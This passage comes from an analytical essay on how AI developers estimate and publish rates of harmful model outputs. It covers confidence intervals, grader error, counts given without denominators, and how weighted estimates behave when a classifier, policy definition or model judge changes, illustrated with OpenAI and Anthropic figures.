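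A reader can calculate 95% intervals from the sample sizes. The GPT-5.4 sample covers March 12 to 26, 2026 and contains about 700,000 conversations. If each conversation supplied one turn, the harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 represents about 444 cases, and the interval is roughly 58 to 69 per 100,000. On the same assumption, GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 per 100,000, from about 200,000 conversations, has an interval of roughly 46 to 66. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

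A published rate may also not fit the listed sample size. For the original GPT-5, the extremism rate is 0.1 per 100,000 turns and the sample is about 200,000 conversations. A single case in 200,000 turns would be 0.5 per 100,000, so the rate must come from more than 200,000 turns. Publishing the number of turns and cases found for each category would resolve the discrepancy.

Those counts would also help catch clerical mistakes. When OpenAI's researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4, they entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They found the error after looking at the results and disclosed that it had favored their method.

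The missing grader error rates are a bigger problem. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and acknowledge that these may be imperfect. If the grader wrongly labeled 0.03% of harmless turns as harassment, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 63.4 per 100,000. An outsider cannot rule this out from the published rates.

Outsiders can roughly check a published rate using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those in production. The rates differed by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. A check this rough might reveal a published rate that was wrong by a factor of 50, but not one wrong by a factor of two. It works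 less well for failures connected to tools and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

### Other published figures

Many safety disclosures give a count without a denominator. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation, for January to June 2026. The company also gave no baseline for its law enforcement referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If such a count doubles, the cause could be more abuse, more users or better detection. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be far more informative if it gave the number of conversations each count was drawn from.

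When outside groups test a system, the harm rate they report is a share of their test conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers an investigation in which researchers from a nonprofit posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. This is evidence that the safeguards can fail, and a single reply recommending ways to self-harm is serious whatever the overall rate. But the researchers chose the conversations to test those safeguards, so the 41% doesn't show how often children receive harmful replies.

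Anthropic has published a figure that is easier to check. In the study of Claude conversations discussed earlier, Sharma and colleagues reported how many conversations they drew, how many passed the screening model, and the results of a test of that model's recall. These details made it possible to recalculate their 0.076% figure under a different recall.

### When the classifier changes

A new classifier or threshold changes which transcripts are in each stratum, but it should not change a properly weighted estimate. Suppose the developer runs a new version on the same week's transcripts, and it flags 20,000 of them, including 2,400 of the 2,990 harmful ones. Reviewers again read 1,000 from each stratum.

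| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged transcripts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful, flagged | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Harmful, unflagged | 990 | 590 |
| Average harmful share of the review sample | 10.05% | 6.03% |
| Average weighted estimate | 0.299% | 0.299% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.100 | 0.079 |

A developer who tracked the share of flagged traffic would think that harm had doubled, and one who tracked the raw share of reviewed outputs that were harmful would think it had fallen by 40%. Only the weighted estimate stays the same on average, and it becomes more precise because the new version misses less harm.

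A developer can check its estimates by scoring one period with two versions of its classifier, drawing a sample from each set of strata and comparing the weighted estimates. Pinterest does this whenever it updates its risk model. A gap too large to be chance points to a mistake in the weights, the counts or the labeling. But with 2,000 reviews for each version, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so two correct estimates could easily differ by 0.2 points. Running both versions for ten weeks would reduce the standard error to about 0.04 points.

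Another check needs no new reviews. The developer runs the new classifier on the 2,000 transcripts from the old sample and adds up the original weights, 10 or 990, of the ones it flags. The total should be close to 20,000, the number of transcripts the new classifier flags in the whole week. A large mismatch would mean the weights or the counts are wrong, though the check can't reveal labeling mistakes.

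### When the definition or the judge changes

A new definition of harm changes the quantity being estimated, so the rate should change even if the traffic and the model stay the same. To compare the new figures with old ones, the developer has to relabel old samples under the new definition. The original weights remain valid because the sampling did not depend on the definition of harm.

Suppose a stricter policy takes effect after the week in the running example, and the following week's estimate is 0.47%. Reviewers then relabel the old sample under the new policy and find 260 harmful flagged transcripts and two harmful unflagged ones. The first week's rate becomes

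$$0.01 \times 26\% + 0.99 \times 0.2\% = 0.458\% .$$

Harm was therefore about equally common in both weeks. Comparing 0.47% with the original 0.299% would have made it look as if harm had risen by more than half. Most of the difference between 0.299% and 0.458% comes from the second harmful transcript found among the unflagged ones, so relabeling several old weeks would give a steadier comparison. If the developer has deleted the old transcripts, reviewers can instead label the first few weeks of new samples under both policies.

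The old classifier may be poor at finding what the new policy forbids. If so, the relabeled estimate is still right on average, but more of the harm will be in the unflagged stratum, so the interval will be wider.

Merging categories causes a similar break. In July 2026, OpenAI combined hate and harassment in its tests with challenging prompts because the two overlapped. GPT-5.4 has separate production rates of 63.4 per 100,000 for harassment and 39.0 for hate. The combined rate could be anywhere from 63.4 to 102.4, depending on how many turns counted in both.

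A new model judge needs the same treatment as a new definition, because it may apply the same written policy differently. Even one misunderstanding by the judge can look like a change in the model's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 13.2% on challenging hate prompts, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

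Changing the judge may affect rankings less than rates. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced the judge in a comparison of 15 models from four companies, only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. But both judges were OpenAI models and may share a bias toward other OpenAI models.

OpenAI's forecasts for harassment show how much a change in measurement can matter. In April 2026, the company estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for the next model. The second figure is 85% lower, but harassment may not have fallen by that much, because the measurement changed between the two forecasts.

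But OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 again with the July method, and harassment was not among the categories where it found a significant difference between the two models. Most of the apparent fall must therefore come from the measurement. OpenAI states that its simulation method had changed too much for GPT-5.5's production rates to be compared with the April forecasts. The more reliable comparison is between the two July simulations, where the only significant changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed mental health replies from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even these changes call for some caution, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not adjust it for testing many categories.
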